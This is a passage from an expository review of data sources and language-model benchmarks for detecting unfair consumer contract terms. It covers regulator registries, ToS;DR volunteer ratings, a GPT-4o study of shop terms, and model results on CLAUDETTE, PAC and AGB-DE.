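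The CFPB rescinded the rule because it considered the costs unjustified by "speculative and unquantified benefits" and the registry unnecessary for monitoring risks to consumers. It had estimated that registering an order would cost a company \$350, that a year of compliance reporting on the order would cost a supervised company \$2,100, and that running the system would cost about \$2.5 million a year for outside vendors and five full-time staff. Most of the companies' costs came from the compliance reports, in which a named executive had to state whether the company had identified any violations of the order. A research corpus needs only the registration, and \$350 for a verified order is reasonable compared with the more than 600 euros AGB-DE cost for each void clause its lawyers found. But the CFPB was assessing the registry as a supervisory tool, and even without the compliance reports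 it would still have had to pay to run the system.

The second registry would have covered more than 7,300 companies. According to the CFPB's *Registry of Supervised Nonbanks That Use Form Contracts To Impose Terms* (2025), they would have reported every year on terms that limit consumers' rights. These terms included liability limits, restrictions on where or when a customer can sue, bans on class actions, limits on posting reviews, and arbitration agreements. The companies would also have reported any ruling by a court or arbitrator on whether such a term was enforceable.

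The CFPB withdrew the proposal partly because the registry would mostly have collected information about lawful terms. Trade associations had complained that a public list would stigmatise companies for using such terms. A regulator looking for violations could reasonably object to collecting lawful terms, but they would have been an advantage in a corpus because they would have shown how common each kind of term is, including in contracts that nobody had challenged.

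Even so, only the enforceability rulings would have served as judgments on the terms. The other entries would have recorded the type of term, much as UNFAIR-ToS does, and legal systems treat the same type differently. American federal law generally favours arbitration agreements, whereas CLAUDETTE's lawyers, applying European law, graded many arbitration clauses clearly unfair. A program trained on both sources would receive contradictory labels for similar clauses unless the data included a field for the legal system.

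### What complaints add

The CFPB also has a database of consumer complaints about financial companies. A complaint is an allegation, so it has less authority than an order, but it comes from the person who chose to accept the terms, which is rare in this kind of data. If a borrower writes that she would have refused a fee had she noticed it, that is direct evidence about her preferences, though her view may have changed after she paid.

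People only complain about what they notice, so complaints become less likely the more completely a business exploits their inattention. In the *mBank* case, the contract let borrowers repay in francs bought elsewhere, and a borrower who overlooked that option would have had no particular reason to complain about missing it.

A trade association argued against the registry of terms using its own economic analysis. According to the CFPB's summary, the analysis found no statistically significant relationship between companies' use of arbitration agreements and either complaints to the CFPB or CFPB enforcement actions. This is weak evidence that the agreements are harmless, because an arbitration agreement only matters once something else has gone wrong, and a customer who disputes a charge will probably complain about the charge rather than the agreement.

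### Mandatory records of platforms' own decisions

The European Union requires structured reporting on a much larger scale. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must send each of their content moderation decisions, with a statement of reasons, to a public database. The records are businesses' decisions about their users, not findings by regulators. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 99.8% of the statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. The database therefore can't supply labels for unfair terms, but it shows how well a compulsory form captures the reasons for a decision.

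The form has 35 fields but omits the moderated content for privacy, so the most informative field is usually a compulsory category, with seventeen options such as "animal welfare" and "protection of minors". In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) examined how well these categories fit platforms' own rules. They split 447 English policy documents from 31 large platforms and search engines into passages and had GPT-4.1 assign categories to each passage, guided by twenty examples.

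The classifier made 6,225 assignments, but most are doubtful. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. Against those labels, the model's precision was 0.298, its recall 0.425 and its F1 0.351. Its accuracy was 0.94, which means little because only 3.8% of the possible passage-and-category pairs were positive. The model was better at the simpler task of detecting whether a passage fits any category. It flagged 60 passages, and the annotator agreed on 37. With only one annotator, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the model, the annotator or the categories.

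Ranucci and colleagues rightly give more weight to the overlap between categories, which is visible in the form itself. The category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories that include age restrictions and prohibited goods, although both also have their own categories. A post that breaks a platform's rule on scams also violates its terms, so the platform can truthfully choose either category, and the form has no rule for deciding between them.

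The classifier chose this catch-all more than any other category, in 21.4% of its assignments. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the form may be partly responsible for vague reporting, since the classifier's choices can't reflect a motive to hide anything. This is plausible, but the model's precision was lowest for the catch-all, at 0.12. Ranucci and colleagues also sometimes treat the 99.8% as the share of statements in the catch-all category, but by their own description, the legal or contractual ground and the category are separate fields. A platform could cite its terms as the ground and still choose "scams" as the category.

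Their main proposal, a compulsory field for the kind of rule, separate from the field for the kind of harm, would also suit consumer enforcement. In P4's case, someone filling in a single "type of violation" field would have to choose between the lost discount, the higher bill and the legal provision. Separate fields for conduct, harm and rule would let them record all three.

Software can also match a decision to the clause it is based on. Eßer and Spanakis, whose work Ranucci and colleagues cite, linked TikTok's statements of reasons to the most relevant clauses in its terms and annotated 100 of the statements. They found that both the statements and the clauses were often very broad. Correctly matching a vague reason to a vague clause adds little, and the same would be true of a vague consumer decision.

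### Settlements without admission

Many cases end in an agreement, often without the business admitting wrongdoing. The CFPB's registry of orders used one heading for both the laws that a company was "found" to have violated and, if it had consented to the order, those that it had allegedly violated. UOKiK ended its cases against T-Mobile and PayPal with commitment decisions, which obliged the companies to change their practices and compensate customers.

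A business can have good reason to settle even if it expects to win. Let $q$ be its estimate of the probability of losing, $L$ the cost of losing, $C$ the cost of defending the case and $S$ the cost of the settlement. If it only wants to minimise its expected costs, it settles when

$$S < qL + C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{S - C}{L}$$

Suppose losing a case would cost a business 8 million euros, defending it 1 million and settling it 2 million. The business then settles whenever it thinks its chance of losing is above 12.5%, so it may settle whether its defence is nearly hopeless or fairly strong. A corpus that includes settlements should therefore record whether each violation was proved, agreed or only alleged. Otherwise, a program trained on the corpus will treat all three as equally certain.

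Settlements can be better than judgments in one respect, because they often produce new wording. Between 1995 and 1998, 1,200 businesses changed or dropped terms after discussions with the Office of Fair Trading, then the British consumer authority. In a project funded by the European Commission, some cable and satellite television operators agreed to return deposits within one month instead of 60 days. A record with both versions gives a detector two nearly identical clauses and shows which one the consumer side preferred. PAC mostly lacks such pairs. The record locates the disagreement more precisely than a ruling that only strikes out a clause, though it doesn't prove that 60 days was unlawful.

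### Cases that nobody brought

The European Commission's report describes a hypothetical case in which 100 firms use the same unfair term. A court orders one firm to stop, and the other 99 can keep using the term until someone sues them too. The term appears only once in a database of decisions. If a researcher labels the other 99 contracts acceptable because no authority objected to them, the training data will contain the same text once as unfair and 99 times as acceptable, and a well-trained classifier will give it a 1% probability of being unfair.

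A correction exists if authorities act against a constant share $c$ of unfair terms. Let $s = 1$ mean that an authority has acted against a term with text $x$, and $y = 1$ that the term is unfair. Then, provided that authorities never act against fair terms,

$$P(s = 1 \mid x) = c \, P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

In the example, the share of unfair terms that authorities act against, $c$, is 0.01, so dividing the classifier's 1% by $c$ gives the correct 100%. But a constant share is unrealistic. If authorities act against one in five unfair mortgage terms and one in a hundred unfair gym terms, no single value of $c$ works for both.

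CLAB's figures suggest how much the share can vary. Of the 865 administrative measures the Commission counted, 625 came from the United Kingdom, where the Office of Fair Trading handled hundreds of cases a year. The British total reflects how the country enforced the directive and is poor evidence that its contracts were worse. CLAB has 189 Swedish judgments from before 1995 and only nine from the following five years. The periods differ in length, but the Commission attributes the drop to negotiations between the authorities and whole industries. The shortage of Swedish cases may therefore mean that contracts had improved, while a shortage elsewhere could mean that the regulator lacked staff. UOKiK's president, for example, complained of serious budget shortfalls in the 2025 review.

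Estimating $c$ requires knowing how many unfair terms the authorities missed, which can't be learned from a database of their decisions. Someone has to read a sample of whole contracts, including those of businesses the authorities have never acted against.

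## Labels made by volunteers and by language models

ToS;DR, short for "Terms of Service; Didn't Read", relies on volunteers to read contracts that no authority has challenged. According to its *About Us* page, the project began in June 2012 as an answer to "the biggest lie on the web", the claim to have read and agreed to the terms. Contributors read websites' terms and privacy policies and grade each service from A to E. The ratings are opinions and not legal advice, according to the *edit.tosdr.org Terms of Service*.

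### How ToS;DR turns passages into grades

A volunteer highlights a passage in a policy and matches it to a "case", a standard statement such as "You cannot delete your content from this service". The passage and the case together make a "point". Each case already has a rating of good, neutral, bad or blocker. Blocker is for practices that ToS;DR considers extremely bad. A curator, a volunteer with extra rights, then approves the point, declines it or asks for changes, according to ToS;DR's *Phoenix for Beginners*. Curators can't approve their own points.

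Because the rating belongs to the case, the volunteer only decides whether the passage matches the case. The collection has thousands of judgments about what policies say, but only one per case about whether a practice is good or bad for users. According to ToS;DR's *What is a Curator?*, curators can also create and change cases, so a fairly small group decides what counts as good or bad across the whole collection.

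The service's grade depends on its approved points. With $g$ good points, $b$ bad points and $k$ blockers, the formula in ToS;DR's *How are classifications calculated?*, which dates from September 2025, starts from the balance

$$s = g - b - 3k$$

A service gets an E if $s \le -10$ or if it has more blockers than good points. Otherwise it gets a D if it has at least three blockers or more bad points than good ones, and a C if $s < 5$. The remaining services get a B if they have any bad points. An A requires no bad points and no blockers.

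A service with 12 good points, 8 bad points and one blocker has $s = 1$ and gets a C. But *Automated Detection and Analysis of Data Practices Using A Real-World Corpus* (Srinath, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) describes a ToS;DR scheme in which a single blocker means an E. The *About Us* page describes another method, which averages scores between 1 and 10. The formula also gives a C to a service whose short policy has three good points and nothing bad, because an A takes at least five good points. ToS;DR's points are therefore more useful as data than its grades.

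### Who makes the labels, and who checks them

*Plain English Summarization of Contracts* (2019), which describes a data set built partly from ToS;DR, notes that volunteers don't need legal training. Experienced contributors can apply to become curators, but there aren't enough of them. In May 2026 about 5,000 points were waiting for review, and ToS;DR's *Temporarily auto-approving points made by trusted Staff members* announced that points from trusted staff would be approved automatically after seven days if nobody objected. Approval can therefore mean that a second person checked the match, or only that nobody objected within a week. The format for a point in ToS;DR's *Developer Platform* includes its status but not how it got that status.

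Software now proposes some of the labels too. ToS;DR's DocBot consists of 123 classifiers, one per case, trained on the volunteers' earlier work. It searches new documents every week and submits points to the curators. ToS;DR's *Welcome, New Curator!* tells curators to decline a DocBot point only if it is "outright incorrect", because later versions are trained on the refusals. This protects the training data from hasty refusals, but it may also let doubtful matches through.

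The documents also change. While preparing the training data, DocBot's developers dropped about 2,000 points whose quoted passage no longer matched the stored policy, probably because the company had rewritten it.

Albert (2012) complained in *How to (not) Read Terms of Service* that people confuse what a company does with what its terms say, and thought ToS;DR sometimes made this mistake. Albert's example was a ToS;DR entry about Google defending users' privacy in court, which may be a good reason to trust Google but isn't a clause anyone accepted. ToS;DR's current guidelines largely deal with this objection by requiring curators to judge only what the policies contain, with a couple of partial exceptions.

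ToS;DR's review process doesn't produce an agreement figure like CLAUDETTE's kappa, because the curator sees the volunteer's choice before judging it. But language models can reproduce many of the labels. *PolicyLR* (Hooda, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) tests a system built on open-source models against ToS;DR's labels and reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Srinath and colleagues use 130 cases about privacy, of which ToS;DR rates 63 good, 35 bad, 25 neutral and 7 blockers. The good cases are useful because they give a program examples of terms that someone considers favourable, not just terms that nobody objected to.

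Srinath and colleagues used the volunteers' matches as positive examples and made negative ones by pairing passages with the wrong cases. When they picked the wrong cases at random, the trained model recognised only 37% of the mismatches between closely related cases, such as "You can delete your content" and "You cannot delete your content". Training it on mismatches of this kind raised the figure to 82%.

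The researchers also tried the model on Airbnb's privacy policy, which no volunteer had annotated. Two of them checked 150 segments against all 130 cases and found 285 matches among 19,500 possible pairs. The paper reports a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.88 on the matches, and a recall of 0.84 on the other 19,215 pairs. These figures can't all describe the same count, because a recall of 0.84 on the non-matches would mean about 3,000 false alarms and a precision of about 0.08. Perhaps the researchers averaged some of the figures over cases, but the result is hard to rely on as it stands.

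Even a perfect model would only reproduce ToS;DR's ratings. Srinath and colleagues warn that the rating scheme may be biased and call for research on what users prefer. They cite earlier research that sorts internet users into five groups by how much they worry about privacy, and one rating per case can't suit all five groups.

### A language model reads 1.8 million shop terms

Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) used a language model for most of the reading in *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*. One shop they describe offered a free smartwatch to anyone who paid the postage. Its terms also signed the customer up for a fitness app at \$86 a month, which the payment page didn't mention.

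The researchers looked for "unfavorable financial terms", which they define as one-sided, imbalanced, unfair or malicious. They identified these terms using a test from American law, which treats a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. They applied the test loosely, treating every financial term as meeting the injury condition, and they say they aren't assessing whether terms are legally unfair.

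The researchers started from a list of the 100,000 most popular websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o looked at each site's address and a screenshot to decide whether it was a shop, and a crawler collected the terms. This produced ShopTC-100K, a data set of 1.8 million terms from 8,251 English-language shops. GPT-4o and the researchers then built the taxonomy together:

1. GPT-4o separated financial terms from the rest, and in a second pass separated unfavourable ones from harmless ones.
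2. A clustering program grouped terms with similar meanings.
3. The researchers looked at the clusters and drafted a list of topics.
4. GPT-4o took random samples from each cluster and either assigned them to a topic or suggested a new one.
5. The researchers reviewed the suggestions, revised the list and repeated the process until every cluster had a topic.

The 22,112 clusters yielded 22 types of unfavourable term in four categories: purchase and billing, post-purchase, account termination and recovery, and legal. They range from automatic subscriptions to restocking fees and the loss of an account balance after a year without use. People made the final decision on every type, but they were mostly judging terms that GPT-4o had already selected. A kind of harmful term that the model consistently classified as harmless was unlikely to get onto the list.

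To test a detector, the researchers drew 250 terms from the unfavourable clusters and 250 from the harmless ones. Three of the researchers labelled the terms independently, without knowing which cluster each came from, and then resolved their disagreements. They don't report how often they disagreed. After removing duplicates, they used 244 terms for training and 245 for testing.

| Version of GPT-4o | Harmless terms wrongly flagged | Unfavourable terms found | F1 |
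|---|---|---|---|
| Given a short definition | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.614 |
| Given the 22 types | 34.4% | 96.6% | 0.825 |
| Given the types and trained on 244 terms | 2.3% | 92.1% | 0.946 |

The taxonomy helped a great deal, and a little training helped even more. But the researchers had labeled the test terms with the same taxonomy, so the score of 0.946 measures how well the model learned their categories, not whether customers would agree with those categories.

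### How common the terms are

Tsai and colleagues ran the trained detector on ShopTC-100K and on 728 more shops from two data sets compiled for fraud research. It flagged 10,150 of 1.9 million terms, about 0.5%. In ShopTC-100K, 42% of the shops had at least one flagged term outside the legal category. About two thirds of the flags in that data set were for post-purchase terms, such as those refusing refunds.

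The 42% is less certain than the F1 suggests. Just over half of the test terms were unfavourable, while in real contracts almost none are. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless terms in real contracts, it would raise about 44,000 false alarms, more than four times as many flags as it actually raised. The real rate must be much lower, presumably because most terms in a shop's conditions are obviously harmless. But even a very low rate matters when the question is whether a shop has *any* flagged term. The average shop has 221 terms. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless term in a thousand, and the errors were independent, a shop of that length with nothing wrong would get at least one flag with probability

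$$1 - 0.999^{221} \approx 0.20$$

Missed terms have the opposite effect, so the true share could be above or below 42%. Checking a few hundred of the 10,150 flags by hand would help narrow the range.

In the two fraud data sets, 47% of the shops overall had flagged terms, though the rate differed widely between the sets (38% and 62%). Tsai and colleagues conclude that such terms aren't confined to scams, which seems right.

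### A lawful clause people dislike and an unlawful one they don't mind

The list of 22 types includes clauses that make the customer pay the cost of returning goods. German law allows this when a customer cancels a purchase, as long as the shop says so beforehand. Such a clause is unfavourable to customers, most of whom would prefer free returns, but it is not legally unfair.

A customer can dislike a clause and still be right to accept it. Suppose two customers dislike a shop's clause charging 5 euros per return, but both click "accept". Another shop offers free returns but charges 2 euros more per order. The first customer sends back one order in ten, so they expect to pay 0.50 euros per order for returns and save 1.50 euros by choosing the shop with the clause. The second sends back half of their orders, so they expect to pay 2.50 euros per order for returns and would have done better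 at the other shop.

A clause in the same shop's terms might send all disputes to the courts at the seller's place of business. This is unfair under the *Océano* judgment, and CLAUDETTE's lawyers would give it their highest grade for unfairness. But hardly anyone would sue over a 30-euro pair of headphones, and few buyers would pay even a few cents to have the clause removed. None of Tsai and colleagues' 22 types specifically covers it. They spent little effort on legal terms, partly because these "are not the primary concern when customers make a purchase". The clause is still unfair in law, because an imbalance can be significant without costing the consumer much.

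| Clause | In law | On the list of 22 types | What customers seem to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays for returns | Lawful in Germany, with notice | Yes | Dislike it, but may prefer the cheaper shop |
| Disputes go to the seller's courts | Unfair under *Océano* | No specific type | Few mind when they buy |
| 10% booking fee, never refunded | Not assessed | Yes | Many angry reviews |

The booking fee comes from National Park Reservations, an American agency that books hotels in and near national parks. The agency charges 10% of the booking total and keeps it if the customer cancels, as its terms clearly state. Tsai and colleagues found that "scam" was among the most frequent words in the company's top 50 Yelp reviews.

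The reviews come closer than the other labels to reporting preferences, because their writers had accepted the terms and paid. The word "scam" also suggests that some of them hadn't known about the fee when they booked. If so, their reviews are evidence of what they wanted and of a mistake the company profited from, which neither a ToS;DR rating nor a legal label provides. But 50 reviews are a poor sample of customers. Someone who read about the fee and thought it a fair price has little reason to write a review, and a word count can't show how many of the angry customers had missed the fee.

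Star ratings are weaker evidence. Tsai and colleagues found that the shops with the most flagged terms had lower scores on Trustpilot, another review site, than 40 randomly chosen shops. But a shop that refuses refunds may also deliver late or send broken goods, and a rating doesn't separate these complaints.

A ToS;DR rating is a less direct measure of preferences, because it records what a few contributors think is good for users in general. The shopping taxonomy is similarly limited, since it mostly shows that a term moves a cost or a risk onto the customer. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) criticizes an earlier project on privacy policies for a related reason. Crowd workers in that project chose from labels that the researchers had fixed in advance, and those labels may miss what consumers care about. Letting people pick out the terms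 that matter to them avoids this problem, though a shopper can consider the returns clause important and still choose the cheaper shop.

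## Language models tested on unfair-terms corpora

Tsai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on categories it had helped to write. CLAUDETTE, PAC and AGB-DE allow a more independent test of language models, because lawyers and officials decided what counted as unfair.

### Three ways to use the labels

Full fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on a large amount of general text. Researchers give it labelled clauses and adjust all of its weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns more from the corpus this way than it does with other methods, including any quirks in how the lawyers applied their labelling guidelines.

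Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses the same labels but leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers can save more memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits each.

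Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher describes the task in words, and the model generates an answer. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no examples, so the researcher uses the corpus labels only to score the answers. The researcher usually still draws on the annotation guidelines when writing the prompt, because it has to explain what "unfair" means.

### Trained and prompted models on CLAUDETTE

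In October 2025, Juttu and colleagues compared all three methods in *Text to Trust*, using the 9,414 sentences of the original CLAUDETTE corpus. For prompting, they told OpenAI's models to act as consumer law experts, listed the main kinds of unfair clause and submitted the clauses in batches of five. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if half the clauses were unfair |
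|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Full fine-tuning | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.90 |
| BERT | Full fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.89 |
| SaulLM-7B | LoRA | 0.736 | 0.975 | 0.839 | 0.84 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | LoRA | 0.891 | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3B | LoRA | 0.582 | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-7B | LoRA | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | Prompting | 0.427 | 0.913 | 0.582 | 0.88 |
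| o4-mini | Prompting | 0.354 | 0.903 | 0.508 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompting | 0.321 | 0.903 | 0.473 | 0.84 |
| o1-mini | Prompting | 0.291 | 0.922 | 0.442 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | Prompting | 0.293 | 0.893 | 0.441 | 0.83 |

The researchers say the prompted models had low precision because they tended to flag borderline clauses. The researchers attribute LLaMA's poor results to a lack of legal training, since SaulLM is as large as LLaMA-7B but had already been trained on 19 million legal documents. That is plausible, but SaulLM was also trained with a lower learning rate, so its legal background may not be the only reason it did better.

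Most of the gap between BERT and the prompted models has a simpler cause. According to *Text to Trust*, every model faced the same test set, but the published figures don't fit that. For each unfair clause in a test set, a detector with precision $p$ and recall $r$ makes on average $1-r$ misses and $r(1/p-1)$ false alarms. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of unfair clauses must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)}$$

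GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.753 implies that the share of unfair clauses in its test set, $\pi$, was about 0.11, the same as in the full corpus. BERT's accuracy of 0.889 implies a share of about 0.52. The researchers had built a training sample with equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, and they seem to have tested the fine-tuned models on part of it. On such a sample, o3-mini's error rates would give it an F1 of about 0.88, almost the same as BERT's.

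In whole contracts, where 11% of sentences are unfair, BERT's error rates on the balanced data would give a precision of about 0.49 and an F1 of about 0.63. Lippi and colleagues' ensemble achieved a much higher F1 of 0.81 in 2018. Balancing the data meant discarding about 7,350 fair sentences that a detector needs in order to learn what harmless terms look like.

BERT's later results fit this estimate. The researchers ran it on 937 clauses from terms that others had collected across the web, and it flagged 188 of them, or 20%. At its error rates, BERT would flag 20% of clauses if 11% were unfair, and half of those flags would be wrong. Nobody checked the 188 flags by hand. The researchers point out that 152 came from pages that were very likely to be real terms of service, but this doesn't show that the clauses were unfair.

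### Naming the type of clause

UNFAIR-ToS, the benchmark version of the CLAUDETTE data, tests whether a model can identify an unfair clause's type. *LexGLUE* (2021) splits the data by date, with terms from 2006 to 2016 for training and terms from 2017 for testing.

*ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way* (Chalkidis, 2023) reports an early test of prompting. GPT-3.5 had a micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels, of 0.414 without examples and 0.647 with eight. A fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, had 0.960, but that score probably makes the task look easier than it is. Chalkidis counts "none" as a ninth label, and if correct "none" answers raise the score, a program that always answers "none" would get close to 0.9. Macro-F1, which averages the labels' separate scores, is a better guide to how well the models recognised each type of unfair term.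 LegalBERT's macro-F1 was 0.830, and GPT-3.5's was 0.325 with the eight examples.

The newest results, from September 2026, are in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* by Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each sentence, they asked eight separate yes-or-no questions, one per clause type, and counted a probability above 0.5 as a yes. They then used 1,000 labelled examples from outside the test set to choose a better threshold for each question.

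| Model | Micro-F1, threshold 0.5 | Micro-F1, chosen thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.582 | 0.757 |
| Jev | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.302 | 0.510 |

Using the labels to choose eight thresholds raised Jev's score by half. Even with the original thresholds, Jev almost always gave a higher probability to a sentence that contained a given type of clause than to one that didn't. Its AUROC, a measure of this ranking that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.994 over the eight questions. Jev could therefore recognise the clause types well, but with the original thresholds it answered yes too often. The same may be true of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which found about nine in ten unfair clauses but also flagged many fair ones. The scores in the table probably aren't comparable with LegalBERT's 0.960, because Deußer and colleagues had no "none" label to count.

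### Letting a program write the prompt

Prompt optimisation is a compromise between prompting and fine-tuning. The model's weights stay fixed, and a program uses labelled examples to improve the instructions. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, applied it to a larger CLAUDETTE data set of 20,417 clauses, using Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. They started with the prompt "Is this clause fair (0) or unfair (1) to the consumer?" and repeated these steps:

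1. Llama classifies 20 labelled clauses with the current prompt.
2. Llama receives its own mistakes and describes what is wrong with the prompt.
3. Llama rewrites the prompt to fix those faults, producing four candidates.
4. The program scores each candidate on 200 labelled clauses and decides which prompt to develop next. It can return to an earlier prompt if the latest ones look worse.

Step 4 takes 800 of the 888 calls to Llama in each round, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that predicts whether Llama would classify a clause correctly with a given prompt. Training the network took 15,000 calls. The network saves that many within 19 rounds, and an average search lasted 35 rounds.

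| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LegalBERT | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Prompt search, scored with Llama | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Prompt search, scored by the small network | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Prompt search, random scores | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Starting prompt | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Always "fair" (calculated) | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Accuracy is again a poor measure, but macro-F1 improved from 0.53 to 0.74. The search achieved two thirds of that improvement even when it scored candidates at random, so rewriting the prompt in response to mistakes probably mattered more than choosing carefully between the rewrites. Two existing prompt optimisation methods did worse than the starting prompt, with macro-F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.22, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these methods received less legal context.

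One of the final prompts is about whether a clause might impose unilateral changes or liabilities or compromise personal information, "ultimately favoring one party over the other". These criteria are close to categories in the CLAUDETTE guidelines. The instructions that accompanied each prompt during the search already described the types of unfair clause that the lawyers marked, so Llama didn't have to infer them from the labels. Even with these descriptions, the best prompt did worse than a support vector machine that only weighs words.

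### Two tests on Polish clauses

*Evaluation of Few-Shot Learning for Classification Tasks in the Polish Language* (Hadeliya and Kajtoch, 2024) reports F1 scores on PAC of 0.833 for GPT-4 and 0.822 for GPT-3.5, both without examples, and 0.911 for a fully fine-tuned HerBERT. GPT-3.5 scored lower, at 0.739, when given sixteen examples.

A program that labels every clause positive scores 0.806 on the same test, which is possible only if about two thirds of the clauses are positive. According to the dataset's description, two thirds of PAC's test clauses are *acceptable*. The models' scores therefore probably measure how well they recognised acceptable clauses, and GPT-4 did only slightly better than a program that accepts everything.

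Braun's 2025 study of question wording also includes PAC. Braun tested whether language models tend to agree with statements whatever their content, as people do in surveys. He put each item to five models in five ways: as a neutral choice between two labels, as a yes-or-no question, and as questions beginning "do you agree", "don't you agree" and "do you disagree". On English legal texts, the models instead answered "no" more often than their answers to the neutral question would predict, and all but one did so even when the wording reversed the meaning of "no".

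The wording also changed the Polish results. With the simple yes-or-no question, four models labelled fewer clauses abusive, but Llama-3.1-8B labelled more, 2,119 instead of 1,561.

Braun's tables count 2,333 of the 3,453 Polish test clauses as abusive, but the dataset's description gives that number for acceptable clauses. If the tables were right, all five models would have flagged acceptable clauses more often than abusive ones when asked the neutral question. It is much more likely that the two labels were swapped in the evaluation. The following figures for GPT-4o are recalculated on that assumption.

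| Question | Clauses judged abusive | Share of abusive clauses caught | Share of acceptable clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it abusive or safe? | 1,499 | 64% | 33% |
| Is it an abuse? | 1,082 | 45% | 25% |
| Do you agree that it is an abuse? | 1,955 | 66% | 52% |
| Don't you agree that it is an abuse? | 2,160 | 70% | 59% |
| Do you deny that it is an abuse? ("no" counts as abusive) | 865 | 35% | 20% |

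The same model, given the same clauses, labels between 25% and 63% of them abusive, depending on the question. Most of the change is in how readily it flags any clause, since correct flags and false alarms rise and fall together. Word choice may also contribute, along with the form of the question. In Polish, a clause can be *abuzywna*, the legal term, without anyone having misused anything. The neutral version uses that term, while the other four use *nadużycie*, an everyday word for abuse or misuse.

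The wording of the clause matters too. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes in phrasing altered the output of unfair-clause classifiers. This is a worse problem for a regulator than a badly chosen question, because the business controls how the clause is written. A company that knew which phrases triggered a detector could reword an unfair term without changing its effect.

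### Whether the models had seen the answers

CLAUDETTE, PAC and AGB-DE are all public, so a model trained on web text after their release may have learned the test clauses and their labels. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that new benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, forums and derived data sets, which makes it hard for developers to filter out every copy. An audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

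*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) proposes that leaked test data partly explains the strong results of recent models on legal tasks. One check is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick out the exact wording of a tax-law data set. A model that does this more often than chance has probably seen the text before. The researchers also wrote new tax cases, which no model could have memorised.

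Checks for memorisation can be inconclusive. Deußer and colleagues suspected memorisation when Jev, which answers without written reasoning, got 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions right, a higher share than on the other subjects. Both open models scored lower on those questions than on the rest. Moving the answers to different letters didn't affect Jev's score, and hiding the question lowered it almost to the level of guessing. Jev therefore hadn't just memorised letters or sets of options, but it could still have memorised whole questions with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would show whether it had.

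There is little sign that leaked labels raised the scores on unfair terms. Hadeliya and Kajtoch suspected a leak in another Polish test, where GPT-4 scored 28 points higher than GPT-3.5 and beat the fully fine-tuned model. On PAC, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were one point apart and well behind the fine-tuned model. Gemma's score of 0.302 on UNFAIR-ToS also seems too low for a model that had memorized the answers. But this is only weak evidence against a leak, and none of the studies checked the clauses themselves for contamination.

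Fine-tuned models can also benefit from leakage between training and test data. *Text to Trust* describes a random sample of clauses but doesn't mention keeping all clauses from the same contract in either the training set or the test set, so BERT may have trained on clauses very similar to those it was tested on.

### Legal judgment or stock phrases

A model might score well even on a perfectly clean test by recognising phrases. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, weighted word counts scored 0.78 and the best language model 0.85, so vocabulary alone was enough to reach most of the best model's score. *Text to Trust* illustrates BERT's use on the open web with a clause that lets Plagramme, a plagiarism checker, change its terms "at any time, at its sole discretion", which a support vector machine from 2018 would also have flagged.

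AGB-DE is a harder test because models must judge whether a clause is void rather than identify its type. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.994 on UNFAIR-ToS to 0.784 on the German clauses. Its F1 was 0.204, and choosing a threshold from the training data didn't improve it. Qwen found no void clauses with the standard threshold and had an F1 of 0.179 with a better one. Both scores are below the 0.40 that a fine-tuned German GPT-2 achieved in 2024. The two corpora also differ in language and legal system, and void clauses are rarer in AGB-DE, which lowers F1. But rarity doesn't affect AUROC, and Jev did well on other tasks in widely spoken languages, so much of the difficulty probably comes from judging whether a clause is void.

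Pairs of nearly identical clauses, which PAC mostly lacks, would separate the two abilities. Academia.edu's termination clause could appear once as written, once with a month's notice, and once with the user given the power to end the contract at any time. The wording would barely change, but only the original lets the company close an account without warning, so a model that flags all three is responding to the phrases. The altered clauses would also reduce the contamination problem because they would be new.

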